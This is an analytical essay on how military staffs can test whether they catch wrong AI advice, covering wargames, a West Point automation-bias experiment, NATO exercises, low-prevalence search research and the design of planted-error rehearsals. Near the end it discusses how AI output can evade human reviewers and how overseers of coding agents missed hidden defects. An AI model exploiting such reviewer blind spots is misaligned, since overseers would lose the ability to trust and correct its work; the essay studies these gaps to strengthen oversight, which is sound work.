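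Officers can also talk themselves out of doubting an AI's result. In another wargame, which Small Wars Journal (2026) described in February, three friendly companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The AI calculated that the friendly force would end at 75 per cent strength and the enemy at 40 per cent, which the staff's "gut check" suggested was too optimistic. When the officers asked for its reasoning, the AI cited the effects of fully available air support. The account presents this as a point in the AI's favour. The AI may well have been right, but its own explanation isn't independent evidence.

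### Who turns to the AI

Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College used a language model most when they were working outside their own expertise. During the 2024–2025 academic year, the college gave a small number of students access to the model in four planning exercises. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, 2025) draws on surveys and the vendor's usage data. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use the model when the exercise put him in charge of supplies or information. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they felt little need for the model and often found its answers redundant.

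The officer reasoned that the model would be better at the basics of an unfamiliar field than at the advanced parts of his own. That may be true, and a beginner may produce a better supply plan with a language model than without one, but he is also less able than a specialist to tell when the plan is wrong. An artillery specialist might see at once that one battalion can't support two attacks at the same hour, while a supply specialist filling in for him might not.

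Students who kept using the model in the later stages of planning reported better answers, and Chapa and Cantu suggest that persistence may have helped. But the students judged the answers themselves, and those working outside their own fields were not well placed to do so.

In the same study, students often turned to each other instead of the model to settle questions and refine their work, which may be a safeguard. If the artillery officer shows his AI-written supply plan to a real supply officer, that officer may catch the error. A two-person staff with AI agents has fewer colleagues who could do this. To help teams get more out of the model, Chapa and Cantu recommend fixed points in the planning process at which people compare their own analysis with the AI's. This could also improve scrutiny if people write their analysis first.

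An exercise could test this directly by giving supply officers and artillery officers the same faulty supply advice, and giving a comparison group of each sound advice. If the artillery officers accept much more of the faulty advice but about the same amount of the sound advice, their lack of supply expertise is the likely reason.

### Exercises with planted errors

No public account of a 2026 staff exercise appears to describe controllers deliberately giving wrong AI advice to the staff. Researchers have shown West Point cadets wrong target identifications, but that was a controlled test of individuals.

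The nearest case is a NATO experiment from late 2025. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* says that experienced war planners received reports from trusted analytical tools, alongside hostile AI tools and a fabricated news video, and had to tell the good sources from the bad. They repeatedly set aside accurate reports in favour of the video, and ordered military action against a fictional region because of it.

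This would be a striking failure, especially if the planners knew that some of the sources were hostile. But the news report rests on an account in *Reality Defender Joins NATO’s Cognitive Warfare Experimentation* by Rauschenbach, head of public-sector business at Reality Defender, which made the video. The company sells software that detects deepfakes, and concluded from the experiment that armed forces urgently need such software. The published result omits the number of planners, how many believed the video, and what a group without the video decided.

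The video also presented false information, which accurate reports contradicted, rather than a bad recommendation. The hostile analytical tools were closer to a wrong-advice inject, but the account does not separate their effect from the video's.

Another NATO experiment, held on 28 November 2025 at the Joint Warfare Centre in Norway, graded only the AI, which explained rules, judged moves and played one of the sides in a wargame. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that the AI on its own told a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. It followed the rules much better after the designers gave it the rules in a structured form. A coherent story that breaks a rule would be good material for testing people, since readers may judge it by its coherence.

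Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist, argues for such tests in the Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know*. He says nobody yet knows how strongly automation bias will affect Army units under the stress of combat. He wants experiments at the Army's combat training centres that vary fatigue, stress, pace and how the AI presents its advice. They could compare rested units with sleep-deprived ones, for example, or present the advice with confidence scores or coloured indicators. Hay cites NASA research in which crews with automated checklists talked less before deciding than crews with paper ones, so observers should record a staff's discussions as well as its decisions.

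### Whether better models make the tests less pressing

The DASH results support a case for putting the effort into better tools instead. Developers had only two weeks to prepare for DASH-2, and one adjustment would have removed most of one tool's bad recommendations. Claude expected future versions to account for details such as cloud, though he still wanted a person to make the final decision. If 97 per cent of a tool's options are viable and only 48 per cent of people's own are, an officer who often overrules the tool may do more harm than one who never does.

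The usual reply is that people check less as errors become rarer. Kahn and colleagues cite research on highly accurate aids that suggests this, and Hay warns that commanders may accept a system's output without checking it. Wilcox and Metcalf also argue that the human problems will persist as the technology improves.

Less checking doesn't by itself cancel the benefit of a better tool. If one tool gives 30 bad options in every 100 and operators catch 80 per cent of them, six get through. If a better tool gives three bad options in every 100 and operators catch none, only three get through. Fewer would get through with the weaker tool only if operators caught more than 90 per cent of its bad options.

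That calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful. Developers will probably fix the obvious ones first, leaving the ones that people find hardest to see. An enemy can also feed false reports to a very good model, and these attacks won't become rarer just because the model improves.

Better models also make natural errors less useful as a test. If 97 per cent of a tool's options are viable, the chance that all ten options a staff accepts are viable is about 74 per cent. The War College got its example because Donovan happened to make a mistake. With a better system, most exercises would end without an error to catch unless the controllers had planted one.

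## West Point cadets shown wrong target identifications

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each was friendly or enemy. They usually then received advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and could change their answer. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 members of the public who did the same task in 2022. Unlike the staffs in recent exercises, the cadets worked alone on a narrow problem, but the researchers knew which advice was wrong.

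### The aircraft task

Participants told the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had only ten or seven seconds for each of the ten test pictures. In the five easier rounds, participants could see enough to work out the right answer using a guide. In some of the harder ones, a feature was completely hidden, so nobody could be sure of the answer.

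The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers said the adviser either had "extensive testing and training" on such aircraft or was still being tested and trained, and they chose at random whether the advice was right. In about one round in nine, participants heard that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the earlier survey that supplied the public's answers, which covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with some background, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this to mean that the middle group knows enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

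That curve counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the fall at the end could partly reflect people rejecting good advice. The share of changes that were for the better is more useful here. Among people who had done badly during practice, it rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as their background in AI increased.

For the comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues kept only people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

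### How often people followed wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues used only the easier rounds to measure errors, since participants could check the advice in those.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed the answer to match wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted estimate, wrong-advice rounds only | 8.3% | 18.2% |

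The adjusted estimates of following wrong advice are about twice the simple percentages because the two use different denominators. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in total, and four of the nine equally likely conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the table. So the simple figure of 3.9 per cent is a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

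About half of the 516 rounds, or 258, should have had wrong advice. Twenty errors in 258 rounds is an error rate of 7.8 per cent. The same calculation for the public gives 143 out of 796, or 18.0 per cent. Both rates are very close to the adjusted estimates, so the statistical adjustment changed little.

According to the paper, this analysis covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the counts don't fit. With two possible answers and advice that is right half the time, the AI would contradict people in about half of the rounds, however skilled they are. The table should therefore contain about 260 cadet rounds, but it contains 516.

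The cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 0.39 times the public's (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.19 to 0.81) in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, practice score, background in AI and beliefs about AI. The size of the cadets' advantage is uncertain, partly because they made only twenty such errors.

Even 18.2 per cent understates how persuasive the wrong advice was, because participants who had already given the wrong answer had nothing to change. The public probably made more of these initial mistakes, so the AI could mislead them in fewer rounds. Counting only people who started with the right answer could therefore widen the gap between the groups.

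### Turning down good advice

The figures for rejected advice look alarming, and they look worse as a share of only the rounds in which the advice was correct. If the cadets had about 258 such rounds, they "rejected" the advice in 229 of them, or 89 per cent. The corresponding figure for the public is 90 per cent.

Most of the recorded rejections of good advice were probably not rejections, because the paper counts people as following advice only if they change their answer to match it. A cadet who correctly identified an enemy aircraft, got the same identification from the AI and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

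*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) states the general rule that researchers can infer reliance only from cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's advice. If the person was right at first, keeping the answer shows sound self-reliance and changing it shows over-reliance. If the AI was right, changing the answer shows sound reliance on the AI, and keeping it means rejecting useful advice.

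*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used measures of this kind, and another ten used an older method based only on whether the advice and the final answer were right. Even under that method, the cadet who was right all along would count as relying on the AI appropriately.

The cadets' practice scores allow a rough estimate of how often they rejected advice that contradicted their own answer. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right. If their first answers were equally accurate in the easier test rounds, they started with a wrong answer in about 59 of the 258 rounds with correct advice. They switched to the advised answer in about 29 of those rounds (258 − 229) and rejected the advice in the other 30, or about half. On the same assumption, wrong advice contradicted a right answer in about 199 rounds, and the cadets followed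 it in 20 of them, or 10 per cent.

The estimate of one half is very uncertain, because the practice rounds had no time limit and the number of rounds with correct advice could differ from 258 by enough to change it to a third or two-thirds. Still, the estimate suggests the cadets were much better at resisting bad corrections than at accepting good ones.

If the test had given only wrong advice, the cadets would have scored about 90 per cent for keeping their right answers, and the trainers would not have seen that they also kept wrong ones.

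Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever made the cadets less likely to follow wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice. The near-identical rates of 44.4 and 45.1 per cent only weakly support this. The cadets were probably right more often at first, so more of the responses counted as rejections would have been cases where they already agreed with the advice. They may therefore have accepted useful corrections more readily than the public did.

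The paper calls the rejections algorithm aversion, but acknowledges that some people may have been confident in their first answer. The comparison with human analysts supports that explanation, because cadets were no more reluctant to take advice from an AI than from a person. They changed their answer in 6.5 per cent of rounds after AI advice and 6.1 per cent after human advice, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper's summary statistics give overall rates about twice as high, so the comparison is more useful than the percentages.

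### Military training and other explanations

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets better judges of when to trust it. West Point's academic theme for 2024–25 was humans and machines, and the cadets scored almost twice as high as the public on knowledge of AI. They were more enthusiastic than the public about its benefits but more doubtful of its accuracy. Members of the public who thought AI was more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by seven points.

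The cadets also changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when its testing was described as still under way (4.6 per cent). The public sample hardly distinguished between the two. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is ordinarily sensible, but both advisers in this experiment were wrong equally often, so the result does not show that the cadets could judge an adviser's real accuracy.

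Skill at the task is probably the strongest rival explanation. The public averaged 52 per cent in practice, about the same as guessing, while the cadets averaged 77 per cent. People who can't tell the aircraft apart have good reason to take advice. In the nine-country survey, Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a perfect practice score changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, while those who got every practice picture wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time.

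Practice score has no significant effect in the regression, but skill could still matter. The score is a crude measure of ability because it is based on only five pictures. The effects of skill could also cancel out, because a skilled participant starts with more right answers, and so has more chances to be misled, but is less likely to be misled each time.

The groups also took the test three years apart, and chatbots came into everyday use in between. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. That is a fair defence of the task, but the cadets were students in 2025, and many had presumably seen a chatbot make a confident mistake, regardless of their Army training.

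Selection may also have helped the cadets. The director of a compulsory international relations course invited 529 of them by email, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 44.6 per cent completed the survey. Those who did may have been more interested or more careful than those who didn't. The public sample came from nine countries, and the regression does not adjust for country, so differences between countries might explain some of the gap.

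Background in AI also didn't predict who followed wrong advice after the regression controlled for the other factors. If the cadets did better because they knew more about AI, individuals with more background in AI should have tended to follow wrong advice less often. The cadets' advantage could still come from other parts of their training, such as practice in making decisions under pressure, but the study didn't measure these.

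A similar gap can appear without military training. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and participants from an online panel made teaching decisions with the help of AI suggestions. Overall, the tutors were less likely to make mistakes when the AI was wrong, although the two groups did about equally well when the AI gave only written reasons. Familiarity with the work, or caring about it, may be enough to produce such a gap.

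The training explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't separate it from the others. Testing new cadets before and after their AI instruction, with a comparison group that took the course later, would provide much more convincing evidence. Horowitz told Defense One (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026) that the result suggested such training could be effective. He added that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

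### Other soldiers and other decisions

Australian trainee officers also resisted wrong AI output, in an experiment with no civilian comparison. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees short films and asked whether they would shoot the person who appeared (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Some films had labels imitating the output of an object-recognition AI, and some of these labels were wrong. Neither right nor wrong labels detectably affected whether the trainees chose correctly.

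The trainees could see whether the person held a rifle or a camera, and they had been warned that labels could be wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the warning may have led some of them to ignore the labels altogether. With 81 participants, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a much larger Israeli study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, examined decisions with graver consequences. It tested 2,015 military personnel on a replica of an AI targeting system. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might be harmed (Shereshevsky, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, 2026). Giving them more detailed information closed the gap.

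This is better evidence of aversion to algorithms than the West Point figures, because it compares targets from different sources. But an officer who is more reluctant to approve an AI's targets can't necessarily tell which ones are wrong, and may reject sound targets while still accepting a bad one.

The participants also knew that nobody would die. A reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the Israeli paper's mention of reports from Gaza that many operators approved an AI system's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. If those reports are right, people may be more sceptical in an experiment than when they have a long list of real targets to get through.

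### What the cadets did not face

The West Point experiment measured only commission errors. Participants could not revise their answer when no advice came, so the researchers could not test whether anyone would overlook an enemy aircraft because the AI gave no advice. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this in later experiments.

The wrong advice was also easier to check than a flawed plan. In the easier rounds, the picture contained the evidence, and participants had already answered before receiving the advice. A military staff might instead receive an AI plan before starting its own, and so have no earlier answer to defend. Deciding first reduced over-reliance in research cited by Zhang and colleagues, but it may also make people cling to their own mistakes.

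Each cadet had about four or five rounds of AI advice, which was right only half the time. That was too few rounds to form a habit, so the experiment can't show whether cadets would check less carefully with a more reliable system. They also had no colleagues to consult.

Results from cadets may also not apply to senior officers. A cadet rarely has to overrule a plan that a commander already likes, and a colonel may have far more experience of war than a cadet but less of AI. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about what shaped their trust in AI for strategic decisions, but did not examine whether they could catch its errors.

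## What the cases share and where they differ

The table sets the West Point experiment beside nine other cases.

| Case | Kind of inject | Did participants expect a test? | Independent source that could expose the error | Control or comparison group | What was measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded airline session under FAA guidance | Mostly real failures, some false indications | Yes | Depends on the event | None | Listed behaviours and outcomes |
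| Boeing 747 emergencies | Real failures, practised and unfamiliar | Yes, but not the form of the unfamiliar ones | Not needed, as the failures were real | Same pilots flew both forms | Correctness of the response |
| Engine-fire message | False information | Knew they were in a simulator | Five other fire indicators | No unaided group | Engine shutdowns, later recollections |
| GPS spoofing | False position and speed | Yes, after questions about GPS risks | An accurate moving map | Only pilots of different experience | Response time and outcome |
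| Hamburg diversion (Zhang and colleagues) | Wrong advice | Knew it was a study | Air traffic control, on request | Eight pilots without AI | Choice, time and spoken reasons |
| Cyber red teams in staff exercises | Disrupted networks, some altered data | Knew it was an exercise | A slow checking procedure | None | Whether staffs recognised and reported the effects |
| NORAD, 1979 | Test data on live displays, by accident | No | Satellites and radars | None | Time until officers judged the warning false |
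| War College wargame | Unplanned flaw in an AI plan | Knew it was a game | The team's own resource limits | None | Organisers' description |
| DASH-3 | Unplanned AI errors | Knew it was an experiment | Briefing documents | People planning without AI | Speed and viability of plans |
| West Point (Kahn and colleagues) | Wrong advice | Yes | The picture, in easier rounds | Rounds without advice, and a public sample | Changes of answer |

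Only the Hamburg trial and the West Point experiment combined planted wrong advice with a comparison group. In every case except NORAD's, the participants knew that nothing they did could hurt anyone.

Most of the cases offered a second source that could expose the error, but people's use of it varied widely. Nearly all the pilots in the fire trials shut down a healthy engine, while NORAD's officers dismissed an apparent mass missile attack within minutes. The officers routinely compared sources and had the sensor data on another display, whereas the pilots had to decide for themselves to check the second source. This may explain the difference, but it is only a guess because the cases differ in many other ways.

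### Best effort and everyday effort

Psychologists distinguish *maximum performance*, how well people do when they know someone is judging them and try hard for a short time, from *typical performance*, how well they do on an ordinary day. *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2013) draws on a 1988 study of job performance under both conditions by Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli. A simulator check or staff exercise comes close to measuring maximum performance. The difference probably matters more for scrutiny than for flying skill, because a pilot who has to fly the aircraft can still easily skip comparing two screens.

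Delta faced this problem in 1994, when it wanted to know whether its pilots used what they had learned in a new teamwork course on real flights. It had results from simulator sessions and from line checks, in which an examiner rides along on a scheduled flight, but many managers thought these showed proficiency well and everyday teamwork badly. *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)* (Klinect, Murray and colleagues, 2003) describes how Delta and the University of Texas instead placed observers in the cockpit on more than 450 regular flights. Pilots received a letter explaining that these were not checks and that all the data would go straight to the university.

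Other airlines took up the method, now called a Line Operations Safety Audit. Observers record no names or flight numbers, crews may refuse an observer, and the airline agrees with the pilots' association beforehand not to punish anyone for what the observers see. Klinect and colleagues exclude line checks and training flights from the audits because they worry that pilots who feel threatened may "fake good performance".

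The FAA's *Line Operations Safety Audits* (2006) similarly says that results from line-oriented training and evaluations can show whether pilots have learned a concept, but not whether they practise it on ordinary flights. Pilots usually fly by the book during a line check, so their shortcuts rarely appear. The FAA also advises airlines to wait at least a year after a major accident before an audit, because pilots will be unusually alert until then. The LOSA Collaborative's *What makes LOSA different from other observational methods?* gives "angel performance" as the reason for leaving out proficiency checks.

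These sources rely on experience with airlines, and none measures the same pilots in a check and on an ordinary flight. The Collaborative also helps airlines run audits, so it has an interest in recommending them. So it is fairly clear that some gap exists, but not how large it is.

A headquarters could use a similar audit to count how often its officers open a second source before accepting an AI recommendation. The audit could not produce a detection rate, because the observer would seldom know which recommendations were wrong. But if officers checked nearly every plan in an exercise and only one in ten in routine work, the commander would know not to rely on the exercise result.

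### Rare errors

Airport screeners mostly see harmless bags and radiologists mostly see healthy patients, much as the user of a good AI adviser mostly sees sound advice. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage-screening task in which people's miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1 per cent of trials as when they appeared in 50 per cent.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. It distinguished people's *sensitivity*, how well they can tell a target from everything else, from their *criterion*, how much evidence they want before they report a target. When targets were rare, people's sensitivity did not reliably change, but they became much more reluctant to report a target. Professional screeners and radiologists did not differ reliably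 from novices in this respect.

An officer who can recognise a flawed plan may therefore let one pass after a month of sound ones. Exercises full of errors may have the opposite effect, leading officers to reject more advice, both good and bad, than they would at work. Extra training in what bad plans look like might not help much, since the officer can already recognise them.

This research may overstate the danger for AI advice. The effect was larger when researchers told people after every trial whether they had been right. In some tasks, such as spotting hazards on the road, it appeared only with this feedback. Officers who learn weeks later, or never, whether a plan was sound may be less affected. Caruso and colleagues also found signs that smaller studies reported more extreme results, possibly because journals favoured striking findings. Looking for a knife in an X-ray picture is also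 quite different from looking for a missing assumption in a plan.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, 2026) tested 60 people and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If they are right, an exercise with an event every ten minutes will hide the problem, because participants have little time to get bored.

Organisations can also plant errors during real work. Many countries require airports to project false images of guns or explosives into the X-ray pictures of travellers' bags. The screener learns at once that the image was a test. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In one experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls, and the T appeared in only 10 per cent of the real trials.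 Adding 50 planted trials to the 250 real ones significantly increased the share of real targets the students found, with almost no false alarms.

The researchers then tracked people's eye movements in a harder version with two kinds of target. Planted trials raised people's detection of real targets from 68 to 76 per cent. People looked sooner at items resembling the target that the researchers had planted most often, but they did not inspect more items.

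An AI planning system could insert an occasional false recommendation in the same way and reveal it before anyone acted on it. This would test people during ordinary work, when they are less alert than in an exercise. But people in a live headquarters could mistake a false plan for a real one, as happened with exercise data at NORAD. A second reviewer might work just as well. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

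### Short sessions and over-reliance that studies create

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete their survey, and each pilot in the diversion study took part for about 90 minutes. Researchers in the ten cases never tracked how carefully people checked a reliable AI adviser over months of use.

The closest evidence is an experiment by Zhang, Tong and colleagues, reported in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* Forty-seven people read 50 short biographies and picked each person's occupation from a list of five. An AI prediction appeared above each biography, and one prediction in every block of five was wrong. Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, the fitted share who accepted the wrong prediction rose from about 47 per cent in the first block to 60 per cent in the last. They also spent less time on each biography as they went on.

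The researchers suspected that experiments cause some of the over-reliance they measure. In many, people make 20 to 50 similar decisions in a row, which is tiring and unlike most real work. To test this, the researchers gave some participants ten short sessions, at least an hour apart. If fatigue were the cause, over-reliance should have stopped rising in this group. It fell slightly among those who saw only the predictions, but rose among those who also saw explanations. Several participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may not have been less tiring.

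The experiment's mixed result left the question open. Zhang and Reicherts (2025), in *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, overstate that result by citing the experiment as finding that over-reliance grew even when people used the AI briefly over a longer period.

Studies can also make people appear to over-rely on AI by withholding information from them. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) discusses an experiment in which people use an AI model to decide whether to book flights that may be delayed. Participants lose 50 cents for each wrong decision, but nobody tells them how common delays are. Without knowing this, they can't work out the best choice, so the researchers can't fairly conclude that participants followed the AI too often.

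The West Point experiment has a similar weakness, because even the adviser described as well tested was right only half the time. The simplest remedy is to tell participants the adviser's actual record, or give them enough practice to learn it.

Participants and systems in other experiments are often unrepresentative too. Raees and Papangelis found that most of the studies in their review used novices, and that about a third simulated the AI.

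Study design can't explain all of the over-reliance, however. The diversion pilots were professionals who made only three decisions, and most of those given only recommendations still overlooked the traffic. Long, tedious experiments probably exaggerate over-reliance, but experts can also over-rely on advice in short, fairly realistic ones.

### Errors that nobody thought to script

Scriptwriters can plant only errors they can imagine, which are likely to be errors that people make. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper on AI systems that do safety research, gives two reasons why reviewers may find AI mistakes harder to spot. AI systems work differently from people, so they may make mistakes that don't resemble human ones. Developers also train them on human feedback, which rewards output that looks correct to human judges, so training may remove the errors that reviewers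 notice and leave the ones they miss.

This argument is about what is likely and does not rest on measurement. Some AI errors have closely resembled human ones, such as the wrong flap setting that a language model gave two pilots at Telluride, or the infrared weapon that an Air Force tool chose in cloudy weather. An experienced instructor could have invented either error, but might miss other kinds and wouldn't know how many.

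The experiments on planted targets suggest that such omissions matter. In another version, Becker and colleagues asked people to search for two rare letters, T and O, but for some participants planted only one of them. Those participants got much better at finding the planted letter but no better at finding the other. A staff that has caught five planted fuel shortages may likewise be no better prepared to catch an AI plan that misreads the rules of engagement.

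Scriptwriters can reduce this problem by collecting errors instead of inventing them. They could run the staff's actual AI system on hundreds of old exercise problems, have specialists look for mistakes in the plans, and replay the flawed plans to other staffs. The specialists would miss some errors too, so they should take plenty of time and compare the plans with what happened in the exercise. They would also have to repeat the work whenever the developer changed the model.

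### How much twenty injects can show

Suppose a staff catches 18 of 20 planted errors, or 90 per cent. The Wilson method, which Zhang and colleagues used to put error bars on their diversion results, gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

where p is the share caught (0.9), n is the number of errors (20) and z is 1.96. The centre comes to 0.836 and the margin to 0.137, so the interval runs from about 70 to 97 per cent. Even a staff that caught all 20 could have a true rate as low as 84 per cent. For the pilots given only recommendations, six of whom over-relied out of eight, the interval is 41 to 93 per cent. Fixing a rate near 90 per cent to within five points either way would take about 140 independent tests.

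Twenty injects given to one staff are not independent tests. The same observant officer may catch most of them, and after the first one everyone starts looking for more. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of injects per staff and ρ measures how similar the results within a staff are, from 0 to 1. If ρ were 0.3, twenty injects given to one staff would provide about as much information about staffs in general as three independent tests. Giving five injects to each of four staffs would be equivalent to about nine independent tests, and giving one to each of twenty staffs would be equivalent to twenty. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and estimating the true value requires data from more than one staff.

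A good detection rate in rehearsal is also weak evidence that a given rejection at work is justified. The table shows how a staff that catches 90 per cent of wrong advice and rejects 10 per cent of sound advice would handle 10,000 recommendations if half were wrong, as at West Point, and if 1 per cent were wrong.

| Outcome | 50% of advice wrong | 1% of advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected | 4,500 | 90 |
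| Wrong advice accepted | 500 | 10 |
| Sound advice rejected | 500 | 990 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 90% | 8% |

With the better adviser, the staff rejects about eleven pieces of sound advice for every error it catches. Its scrutiny still helps, because it reduces the share of accepted advice that is wrong from 1 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. Eleven false alarms are acceptable if each one only makes an officer spend ten minutes looking again and the error caught would have sent a convoy onto a destroyed bridge, but not if each one means that a patient is flown past the nearest hospital.

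The same staff would probably behave differently with the better adviser. Suppose it grew more trusting as errors became rare, and caught 65 per cent of wrong advice and rejected 2 per cent of sound advice. It would catch 65 errors and reject 198 sound recommendations, so about a quarter of its rejections would be justified. A commander who looked only at that share would think the staff's judgement had improved, although the staff now accepted 35 wrong recommendations instead of 10.

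Without planted errors, a staff using this adviser would have to review 2,000 recommendations on average to meet 20 wrong ones.

### What a rehearsal of AI advice would need

The participants must be able to find the error with the material they have. Otherwise, accepting the advice may be their best decision. Zhang, Buchner and colleagues found in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* that explanations of an AI's output reduced over-reliance in easy decisions but not in hard ones. Designers could test each planted error on a few specialists who are told that the plan contains a mistake. If the specialists can't find it in the time allowed, a staff that misses it has not shown poor scrutiny.

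Most of the advice should be sound, and the wrong advice should look no different. If twenty teams each reviewed ten plans, one of which was wrong, the designers would have 20 chances to measure detection and 180 to measure false rejection. The wrong plan should come at a different point for each team, and a plan that is wrong for one team should be sound for others, so that teams would gain little from hearing about the exercise beforehand. One error in ten is still far more than a good adviser makes, but it is closer to ordinary work than one in two.

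Teams in another group should get the same problems, documents, time and mix of specialists, but no AI advice. Some of their members will probably make the planted mistake on their own, and the designers should not attribute that share of the mistakes to the AI.

Finally, observers need a record of what people checked as well as what they decided. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, though how often they found the defects varied substantially. An observer who counted their checks or asked how confident they were would have learned little about whether they had found the defects.

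Better displays don't necessarily make reviewers more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people reviewing an AI agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

Designers should therefore write down, before the exercise, which evidence would expose each planted error, and then log whether anyone opened it and what they concluded. For an AI plan that sends one artillery battalion to support two attacks at the same hour, the evidence might be the battalion's firing schedule. A team that never opens the schedule needs a habit of checking, while one that opens it and overlooks the clash needs to know more about artillery.
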